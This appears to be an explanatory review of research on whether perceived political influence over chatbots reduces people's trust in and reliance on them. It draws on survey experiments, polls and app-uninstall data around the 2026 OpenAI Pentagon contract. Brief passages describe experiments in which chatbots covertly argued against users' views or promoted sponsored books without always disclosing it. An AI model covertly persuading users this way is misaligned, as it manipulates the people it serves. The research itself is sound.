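# Does perceived political influence over a chatbot change how much people rely on it?

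## Political influence, trust and reliance: what is being measured

Perceived political influence over a chatbot is a user's belief that a government, party, owner or sponsor shapes the chatbot's answers, whether or not the belief is true. Political scientists and psychologists have recently begun to test its effects. People who hold this belief might trust the answers less, act on them less often, or stop using the chatbot. They might also rely on it as much as before and only report lower trust in surveys.

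Suppose two Republicans ask ChatGPT whether rent control makes affordable housing more plentiful, and both are told that most economists think it does not. One has just read that Sam Altman, chief executive of the company behind ChatGPT, gave $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. The other has read nothing. These facts are real, and so is a matching set for Democrats, which includes Altman's personal donation of $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, showed these facts to American survey respondents before a short conversation with ChatGPT. Each person saw the set that tied Altman to the out-party, the party that person opposes. The chatbot and its instructions were the same for everyone, so any difference in how people responded came from what they had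 read.

### Actual and perceived influence

Altman's donations show a chief executive's political sympathies, but they are not evidence of how anyone trained the model, so a user who infers from them that the answers are politically influenced may be wrong. Influence can also go unnoticed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez (2026) assigned some of 3,160 participants to a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. These participants were not told about this and had no cue to suspect it. Their views hardly changed, but a warning cannot explain that, because they received none. Slant, a lean in an answer's content or framing toward one political side, differs from both actual and perceived influence, because an answer can lean without anyone intending it and a chatbot with a partisan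 owner can still answer even-handedly.

Users can suspect several kinds of actor of influencing a chatbot, and recent American politics offers examples of most of them. As DiGiuseppe and Robison recount, Trump has called AI "woke" (socially progressive) and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Some users will see this as a correction, and others as a government setting the political tone of chatbots. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has blamed left-wing bias on training data. Prominent Democrats have pointed to prejudices about social groups that models may absorb from human writing. Donations by AI companies and their executives tie owners to parties and helped inspire "QuitGPT", a campaign among left-wing organisers that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

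Commercial sponsorship is a less partisan form of influence over a chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, some with help from chatbots instructed to promote sponsored titles. One version warned readers beforehand and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored".

These suspicions differ in whether they involve a motive for slanting a chatbot's answers, a way of doing it, or both. Skewed training data can give a model a political lean that no one intended. A donation suggests a motive but not a way of changing the answers. A government or sponsor that writes the chatbot's instructions has both a motive and a way to act on it, so a user who learns of the instructions has much better grounds for discounting an answer than one who learns only of a donation. Information about who made, owns,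 funds or instructs a chatbot counts as a provenance cue. Experiments on these cues can get different results simply because their participants learn different kinds of things.

### Why the source of a message matters

The experimental study of suspected motives goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who studied US Army orientation films. Viewers who thought a film was propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought it was meant to inform. But the viewers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who are suspicious of films may be hard to persuade by any means.

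Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four current controversies, keeping the text the same but varying the source named at the end. One article discussed whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Some copies named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, and others named the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. On a quiz straight after reading, students answered 84.0% of the factual questions correctly when the article came from a trusted source and 81.5% when it came from a distrusted one, a difference well within chance. But across the four topics, opinion shifted toward the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader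 as knowing what the writer was saying but not believing it.

Four weeks later the gap had nearly closed, at roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer spontaneously linked them to their sources. This "sleeper effect" needs some caution because the main analysis rests on 61 students, and in follow-up experiments over the next two decades the pattern came mostly from trusted sources becoming less persuasive, with no significant rise for distrusted ones. It is still relevant to chatbots because almost every experiment on political cues measures opinion within minutes of the cue. The 1951 design also had no unsigned article, so it cannot show whether *Pravda*'s name made an article less persuasive or Oppenheimer's made it more so. A modern control group that receives no information about the chatbot provides the missing baseline.

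Hovland's school later divided a source's credibility into expertise, meaning whether the source knows the truth, and trustworthiness, meaning whether it will report the truth honestly. A Macmillan social psychology textbook gives the example of an actor who recommends an insurance company in a commercial. The actor may know little about insurance and is paid by the company to recommend it. Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in both expertise and trustworthiness, but a political cue about a chatbot bears mainly on trustworthiness. Our Republican may be sure that ChatGPT knows economics and still suspect that its makers have biased its answers.

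*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) explains how people respond to advertising and selling. Consumers have working theories about what marketers want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Recognising something as a tactic changes what it means to a person. A friend's restaurant tip, for example, becomes an advertisement when the friend turns out to be on commission. Similarly, a user who has been warned about political influence reads a chatbot's "you raise a fair point" as a technique rather than a courtesy. But the user has to connect the influence to the conversation. Someone can know who owns a chatbot and never think of it while asking about rent control, in which case the theory predicts no resistance.

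Users who do make the connection might respond in one of two ways. They might use the source as a shortcut, discounting an economic argument because of which side it comes from and ignoring it without the work of weighing it. Research on motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side, predicts instead that the cue reminds users that they are Republicans or Democrats, and that they defend their position by looking for flaws and arguing back. Hovland and Weiss's students learned the facts equally well from *Pravda*, so they clearly kept listening, though they were in a classroom with a quiz to come. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the two predictions using the transcripts of the conversations in their study, which fit arguing back better than ignoring the argument.

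Whether suspicious users go quiet or argue matters for measurement as well as theory. If they go quiet, short conversations are a sign of lost influence. If they argue, they can spend more time with a chatbot and send it more messages while being persuaded less, so treating those figures as measures of influence would be misleading.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Other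 factors also affect each step. For example, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or feel confident enough to do without it. Lee and See therefore wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. With chatbots, over-reliance means following wrong answers, under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and calibrated reliance means doing neither. A political warning that makes people rely less on a chatbot may therefore help or harm them, depending on whether the chatbot's answers are right.

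Recent experiments show that people can trust one adviser much more than another without a detectable difference in how they act. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser, a large gap in research of this kind. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 after no advice, with no significant difference between any two groups.

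Neither chatbot nor human advice detectably changed donations, so extra trust in an adviser had little chance to affect them. When the advisers named a sum, chatbots and humans also suggested almost the same one on average (£36.7 and £35.9). These results therefore don't rule out an effect of trust on conduct.

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*) asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, written by an early version of ChatGPT. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from "a moral advisor". Among those who followed reasoned advice, the ChatGPT label lowered the adviser's rated moral authority from 3.19 to 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6. Judgments followed the advice under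 either label. With ChatGPT named, 70% approved of pushing when the advice favoured it and 27% when it did not, compared with 75% and 18% for the moral advisor. The gap was 14 percentage points smaller for ChatGPT, which is consistent with its lower ratings, but the difference between the labels was not significant.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed a model's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. Among the 26 participants, the interface lowered stated trust in the model by a medium amount (0.44 standard deviations) but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in reliance, so the result does not show that reliance stayed the same. To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect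 is smaller than a size they chose in advance.

Convenience can also lead people to rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more, because asking an expert risked embarrassment. A person who dislikes a chatbot's owner may keep using the chatbot for equally mundane reasons.

### How researchers measure reliance

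Studies of political cues most often measure belief change. Respondents rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking to the chatbot, and the difference is the persuasion effect. For example, if a user's agreement that rent control helps falls from 3 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the effect is one point. Researchers then test whether the effect is smaller among people who saw a warning.

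For questions with a numerical answer there is a finer instrument, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that 40% of a city's households rent their homes, the chatbot answers 60%, and the user settles on 46%. The weight is (46 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.3. A user who ignores the chatbot scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. If a second user with the same first guess has heard about the chief executive's donations and settles on 42%, the weight is 0.1, and the cue appears to have reduced reliance on the chatbot by two thirds. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first guess. It also requires numerical answers, so it does not apply to most political disagreements.

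*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, mostly from experiments that did not involve chatbots. People moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward those whose descriptions suggested good advice. Descriptions clearly affected how much people relied on an adviser, but even unfavourable ones did not eliminate that reliance. The descriptions concerned competence, such as whether the adviser was a novice or an expert, so the studies provide more evidence about expertise than about suspected motives. Bailey and colleagues also note that moving halfway toward advice is usually sensible if the advice is independent and well-intentioned. A political cue gives people reason to doubt that the advice is well-intentioned.

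Weight on advice does not measure whether people were right to follow the advice. Measuring that requires questions with known answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used 50 prediction tasks and measured how often people switched to the AI's answer, how often they took up its correct advice, and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. For example, two users might each disagree with a chatbot on 20 yes-or-no questions, of which the chatbot gets ten right. If one user switches only on the ten it gets right and the other only on the ten it gets wrong, they have the same switching rate, but the second user would have answered more questions correctly by ignoring the chatbot.

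Checking is harder to interpret, because a user who looks up a chatbot's claim and then accepts it is still relying on the chatbot, though carefully. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users and found no detectable link between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (a correlation of .01, with a margin from −.15 to +.17). The survey measured each attitude with a single question, and checking was self-reported. Most respondents were students, many of them in computing and engineering, who may check out of habit.

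Logs of real conversations avoid self-report but record only what happens in the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two large collections of chats. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest were classified as accepting, a category that includes users who simply moved on, silently disbelieved the answer, or looked it up outside the chat.

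Continued use probably matters most to the companies and is the least visible in experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions, separately from belief change and general trust in AI. In Lee and See's terms, willingness is an intention, which comes one step before behaviour. Behaviour includes both cancelling a subscription and opening the same app again the next morning out of habit.

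### From one conversation to everyday use

Most experiments on political cues measure belief change after one short conversation. This measure is cheap and the same for everyone, and random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the cue. It is also closer to reliance than a question about trust, since the user has encountered an argument and either changed their mind or didn't. But the rating after the conversation is still a survey answer. A Republican who has just read about Altman's donations may be persuaded but unwilling to say so, or may report a change of mind that lasts only a few days.

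A larger problem is that researchers pay participants to have the conversation. Velez points out that this design measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, which may rarely happen in ordinary use. People can change the subject, close the window or never raise politics. Hovland and Weiss had the same worry in 1951 about their "captive audience" of students. The problem matters for studies of political cues because a suspicious user's most natural response may be to take the question elsewhere, which participants can't do when the experiment supplies both the topic and the chatbot.

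Velez also explains why a single conversation can understate a chatbot's influence. Participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas the chatbots people normally use often remember earlier exchanges and adapt to them, which could build trust. An everyday chatbot can also return to a subject over weeks. Nobody can tell in advance how well a warning would work under those conditions. Its effect might fade, as the sleeper effect suggests, or months of useful answers on nonpolitical subjects might outweigh it, or news stories about the company might keep renewing it.

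## Surveys and app data on trust in politically connected AI companies

Opinion polls can measure what the wider public thinks of AI companies, and app data can show whether people keep using a chatbot after its maker becomes a political story. An experiment based on a single conversation can't measure either. But polls record only what people say about trust, and app data record only how they use an app. People also aren't randomly assigned to see a news story, so a change in opinion or use usually has several possible causes.

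### Companies, regulators and answers

"Trust in AI" can refer to at least three attitudes. A person might think ChatGPT's answers are accurate, but dislike how its maker, OpenAI, behaves and doubt that the government will keep the company in check. News reports often don't distinguish between these. The Washington Times (2026) described a partisan gap in trust in artificial intelligence, but its main evidence was a ranking of company reputations and a poll about regulation, neither of which measures whether people believe what a chatbot tells them.

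*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran from 17 to 23 February 2026. Respondents were asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". For the government, 67% answered "not too much" or "none", and for companies 59% did.

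The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies Americans think of most. Between 13 February and 3 March, 18,523 people each rated three companies they knew on qualities such as trust, character and business trajectory (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, came 15th and OpenAI 68th.

The best evidence on trust in chatbots' answers comes from an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. The survey asked how often they trusted political information from traditional media, social media and AI chatbots. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that 37% trusted traditional media "most of the time" or "just about always", compared with 20% for social media and 12% for chatbots. More than half said they almost never trusted chatbots for political information.

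Two polls from 2026 come closer to the question of bias. In early June, pollsters for the news service The Center Square asked 2,585 voters whether they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, and 57% answered "not very much" or "not at all" (*Poll*, 2026). The question combines accuracy and bias, so a voter who thinks chatbots are inaccurate but impartial gives the same answer as one who suspects a political slant. Between 6 and 16 March, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate to vote for, and 63% were uncomfortable (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

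### Where the parties differ

The table gives the answers by party and includes Pew's earlier results from August 2024, as published in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Attitude toward | Answer and date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
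| Regulators | The same, February 2026 | 61% | 74% | Pew Research Center |
| Companies | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60% | 59% | Pew Research Center |
| Companies | The same, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | Pew Research Center |
| Answers | Trust chatbots for political information, October 2025 | about 10% | about 10% | Shin |
| Answers | Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information, June 2026 | 39% | 34% | The Center Square |
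| Answers | Uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, March 2026 | 59% | 63% | Verasight |

Republicans and Democrats differ by 12 or 13 points in their trust in AI companies and regulators, but by at most five points in their trust in AI's answers. The Center Square describes its 39% and 34% as people who trust AI "a great deal", but the figures probably include milder favourable answers too, since 57% of voters were distrustful and that would otherwise leave hardly anyone giving those answers. Its five-point gap between about 900 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats is only just larger than sampling error. Verasight's four-point gap comes from a smaller sample and could easily be chance.

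The partisan gap in confidence in regulators has reversed since 2024, when Republicans were less confident than Democrats by 16 points. Emily Guskin and Elizabeth Schreier, in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), suggest this is because a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican is now. If they are right, many people answer according to who is in power, and their answers contain little information about AI. Trust in companies moved in a similar way. The national figure was 59% in both years, but only because a seven-point fall among Republicans offset a six-point rise among Democrats.

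OpenAI's reputation also became more partisan. Its score in the Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios puts the gap at 12 points in 2026. Harris collected most of the 2026 ratings before OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon on 27 February, so the contract cannot account for much of the change. Anthropic's gap was one point in 2026, but the poll had not covered the company before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. About 325 people rated each company, perhaps 150 from each party. With samples that small, a 12-point gap is probably still too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

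One poll does find a sizeable party gap on accuracy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, and 57% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the question covers everything AI might add to the internet, including fake images and automated articles, so a person can expect a negative effect and still believe what ChatGPT says about rent control. The same respondents hardly differed by party in their own use of AI: 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used it many times or almost every day in the past month.

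The small gap on answers has two possible explanations. Most people may not think of chatbots as belonging to a political side, or Republicans may distrust them as "woke" about as often as Democrats distrust them because their makers work with Trump. None of these polls asked which way people thought the answers leaned. They also asked about AI or chatbots in general, so a Republican preference for Grok, for example, would not show up.

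Independents were the least trusting group in The Center Square's poll, at 28%, and the least comfortable in Verasight's, where 67% were uncomfortable. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about political candidates. caucusai (2026) reports in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* that 14% chose AI, 36% chose the candidates, 14% rated them equal and 36% thought neither was accurate. Among independents, 56% chose "neither". Independents seem to be wary of political information from any source, which is different from suspecting that one side controls a chatbot.

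### The Pentagon contract and QuitGPT

Four days after Pew finished its interviews, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government gave chatbot users an unusually public political cue. Until recently, Anthropic had been the only leading AI company approved to work on the military's classified systems. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that it let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Hegseth threatened to end the company's contract and label it a national security risk if it refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the terms, arguing that AI systems were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. He also refused to let the models be used for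 mass surveillance of Americans.

On Friday 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology within six months. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the classified network instead, in a deal worth up to $200 million.

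Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's position, and he said OpenAI's contract contained the same limits on surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had wanted. Many users saw the deal as opportunistic. By Monday Altman agreed that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote in a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

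The contract renewed interest in QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions. The operator of its Instagram account said it gained about 10,000 followers after the news. On Reddit, a post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and other users posted guides to switching to Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some people also cited a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a political group supporting Trump.

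Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower of what American users did next. ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose 775% that day, then doubled on Sunday. Claude's US downloads grew 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling over the two days. Claude rose to first in the US App Store, from 124th a month earlier.

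### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

A 295% rise means that people deleted the app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. We can't calculate what share of users left, because Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls for either day. Suppose an app has 50 million American users and 50,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would mean an additional 147,500 deletions, or about 0.3% of users. If 500,000 people deleted it on an ordinary day, the same rise would mean losing an additional 3% or so.

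Lee compares the rise with an average "9%" over the previous 30 days. This is the average day-to-day change in uninstalls, not the share of users who delete the app. It suggests that uninstalls normally swing a good deal from day to day rather than growing steadily, since 9% growth every day for 30 days would leave them about 13 times as high. Such swings make the average positive even when there is no overall growth. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although the number is back where it started.

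Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable, and they confirm that uninstalls rose unusually. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also from Sensor Tower, places the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March rather than on the first weekend, again at roughly three times the app's average. In the example above, the app would lose an additional 1.6 million users, or 3.2%, over 16 days at three times the ordinary rate, so the length of the protest would have mattered far more than the spike on its first day.

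By April the effect was much smaller. The technology site AIChief cites Sensor Tower figures showing that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year before and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT's monthly users also grew 78% over the year to April. If both figures cover the same countries, the average user was about 30% more likely to delete the app in April 2026 than in April 2025.

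Other figures from the first weekend look less dramatic in context. ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% on Saturday after rising 14% on Friday, which left them about where they were on Thursday. Its daily US users also fell 13% on Saturday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, which suggests that much of the drop was the usual weekend lull. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday than on Monday 23 February, a difference that may also partly reflect the weekend.

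Lee gives an absolute number only for the reviews, reporting more than 5,000 one-star ratings on 2 March. That is many people, but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Lee does not report what the reviewers wrote, so the ratings could express anger about a military contract just as easily as disappointment with an answer.

Claude's numbers rose so steeply partly because it started small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if 1% of ChatGPT users had installed Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Even if all those users had left ChatGPT, it would have lost only 1% of its audience.

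### Both apps in the following months

Huang reports that Claude had more daily US downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March and that ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before. Worldwide, ChatGPT kept growing. It passed a billion monthly users in May and had more than 1.1 billion by the end of that month, compared with 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Hess (2026), citing internal company data in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users at the end of July.

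The US data are less favourable to OpenAI. Apptopia, a second analytics company, publishes monthly briefs on the American market that track each app's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps. The first brief for this period is *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Month | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

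ChatGPT's share had been falling since at least August 2025, when it was 57%. It fell by just over three percentage points in March, the first full month after the contract, but it had fallen by just as much in February, almost all of which came before the contract. The boycott is therefore not detectable from these figures alone. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained the most before March, and its share doubled between August and February.

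Claude's rise is harder to explain without the dispute, but it also began earlier. Its share more than doubled in February, which began with Super Bowl advertisements for Claude that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Apptopia credited Claude's success that month largely to product improvements and advertising campaigns, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". A month later, Apptopia reported a 167% jump in Claude's daily users, which its head of research, Tom Grant, called "a step function, not a trend line". A sudden jump fits a news event better than gradual product improvements, but it also fits a marketing push. Huang reports that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

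Paid advertising seems to have had little direct effect on traffic to Claude's website. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that the web analytics firm Similarweb attributed only 0.46% of the site's traffic to paid sources. Nearly three quarters of visits came from people who went straight to the site, though some may have seen an advertisement or a news story first. The share of new users still using the site after six months also rose from 25% to 45%. The dispute probably brought many people to Claude sooner than they would otherwise have come, and some stayed because the product was useful.

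The growth did not last through the summer. Apptopia found that by August, Claude's daily US users were 12.4% below their June peak and its downloads were 57% below their March high. Many consumer boycotts fade in a similar way, but most rival apps were also losing daily users in August.

Sources disagree on whether people left ChatGPT for Claude or simply added Claude. Huang writes that many of those who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, because 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. These findings are compatible because Claude's audience grew so much that the number of its users without ChatGPT increased even as their share fell from about 42% to 34%. Some of those users may well have switched, but the overlap in May does not suggest a thorough boycott.

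### Protest or doubt

People can delete an app to punish a company while still believing everything its chatbot told them. So although the uninstalls measure behaviour, they don't by themselves show that political suspicion makes people rely less on a chatbot.

The reasons people gave in public suggest that they were protesting. They objected to the military contract, Altman's change of position and Brockman's donation, and did not claim that ChatGPT's answers had become less accurate. The contract gave users grounds to think that OpenAI wanted to please the government, but it covered the use of models on a classified military network and gave the government no evident way to alter what ChatGPT tells the public. Many of the protesters also moved to another chatbot, so they cannot have lost faith in chatbots generally.

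Posts that attract thousands of votes are not a representative sample of the people who deleted the app, and some of those people may have reasoned that a company eager to please Trump would eventually slant its answers. Nobody has shown that most of them were Democrats, though that is a natural assumption, and Sensor Tower's data do not identify anyone's party. A short survey could settle much of this by asking former users whether they thought ChatGPT's answers were biased and whether they would trust the same answer from Claude.

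Many people in the wider public use chatbots despite having little trust in them. In the Weidenbaum survey, about 20% of Americans had used a chatbot for political information in the past week, while 12% trusted chatbots for it most of the time. Even if everyone in that 12% had used one, about two fifths of users did not trust chatbots that often. Shin found a similar pattern with older media. In the past week, 73% of Republicans had used traditional media for political information, but only about a quarter trusted it. Among the heaviest AI users in the Annenberg survey, 49% expected AI to make online information less accurate.

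Chatbot use has also grown, while confidence in AI companies has not. In Pew's surveys, 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in 2024, and 49% said they used one in 2026. The actual rise was probably larger, because the 2024 figure also counted people who had stopped using them. Sensor Tower expected people worldwide to spend 36 billion hours on AI apps in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Yet in a CNN poll published in June 2026 and cited by ABC News, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best for their users.

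Americans' use of AI fell during 2026, though apparently not because their opinions of it had worsened. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in late winter and early summer. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Apptopia's count of daily users, which leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, peaked in May and then fell for three months in a row. By August it was 13.9% below the peak, although the market was still larger than a year before. School and university holidays may explain part of the decline, since students are frequent users.

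Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots at all. Pew asked the half of adults who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons, and 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information. More people cited a lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal data (54%). The list did not include the companies' politics, so Pew's figures cannot show how many people avoid chatbots for that reason.

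App data also don't show how much people rely on what chatbots tell them. A Democrat who deletes ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract and asks Claude about rent control instead may rely on chatbots as much as ever. Another who keeps ChatGPT but no longer believes what it says about politics still counts as a daily user. Detecting that loss of trust requires measuring what people believe before and after they read an answer.

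## Warnings that a chatbot is biased against the user's party

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured this in an online survey experiment between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Each of their 2,144 American respondents held an economic belief that most academic economists reject and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. They randomly chose which respondents would first read a warning about the chatbot's politics, so the experiment can test whether suspicion makes a chatbot less persuasive, at least over a few minutes.

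### Four screens before the same conversation

The study covered six economic misconceptions, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for US citizens, and that the government should budget like a household. The other three concerned rent control, trade deficits and buying American-made goods. On each topic, respondents chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). Those who agreed at least moderately with a misconception then discussed it, or one picked at random if they held several. Afterwards they answered the same questions again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' view scored 0.

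Respondents knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the underlying model, GPT-4.1, to persuade respondents of the economists' view without inventing evidence, and let it choose its arguments, tone and style.

Just before the conversation, each respondent saw one of four screens. The control group saw only a request to wait and click. A second group read a general warning that AI companies try to reduce bias but don't fully succeed, and that the chatbot's answers were "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

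The light warning depended on the respondent's party. Republicans read that models like ChatGPT learn from a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read the same about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. Both groups read that the answers might therefore lean toward the other side on political topics.

The heavy warning used a similar text but added donations and remarks that tied Sam Altman to the other party. The version for Democrats also mentioned his recent criticism of their party's economic ideas. Republicans saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, and Democrats saw one of him with Trump at the White House.

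The facts about Altman were accurate, but the two accounts of the training data suggested opposite biases, and each respondent read only the one that suggested bias against their own party. At the end of the survey, DiGiuseppe and Robison told respondents that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

### How much less persuasive the chatbot became

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The proportional loss of persuasion from the heavy warning is therefore

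(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.28

or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. For the light warning the loss is about 23%, with an interval from 9% to 35%.

Complete changes of mind were also rarer after the heavy warning. In the control group, 34.4% of respondents either switched to the economists' view or stopped agreeing with the misconception, compared with 22.1% after the warning.

The percentage losses may be underestimates. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so no group shows how beliefs would have changed without a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just endorsed a misconception, and some of them would probably have endorsed it less strongly the second time anyway, because survey answers fluctuate. If this accounts for 0.2 points of the decline in every group, the chatbot's own effect would be 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 points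 after the heavy one, a loss of 34%.

The undirected warning had no detectable effect. Respondents who read it ended up agreeing with the misconception 0.03 points more than the control group (margin of error about ±0.17 points). A small effect remains possible, since at the upper end of that range the warning would have reduced persuasion by a sixth. But both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one.

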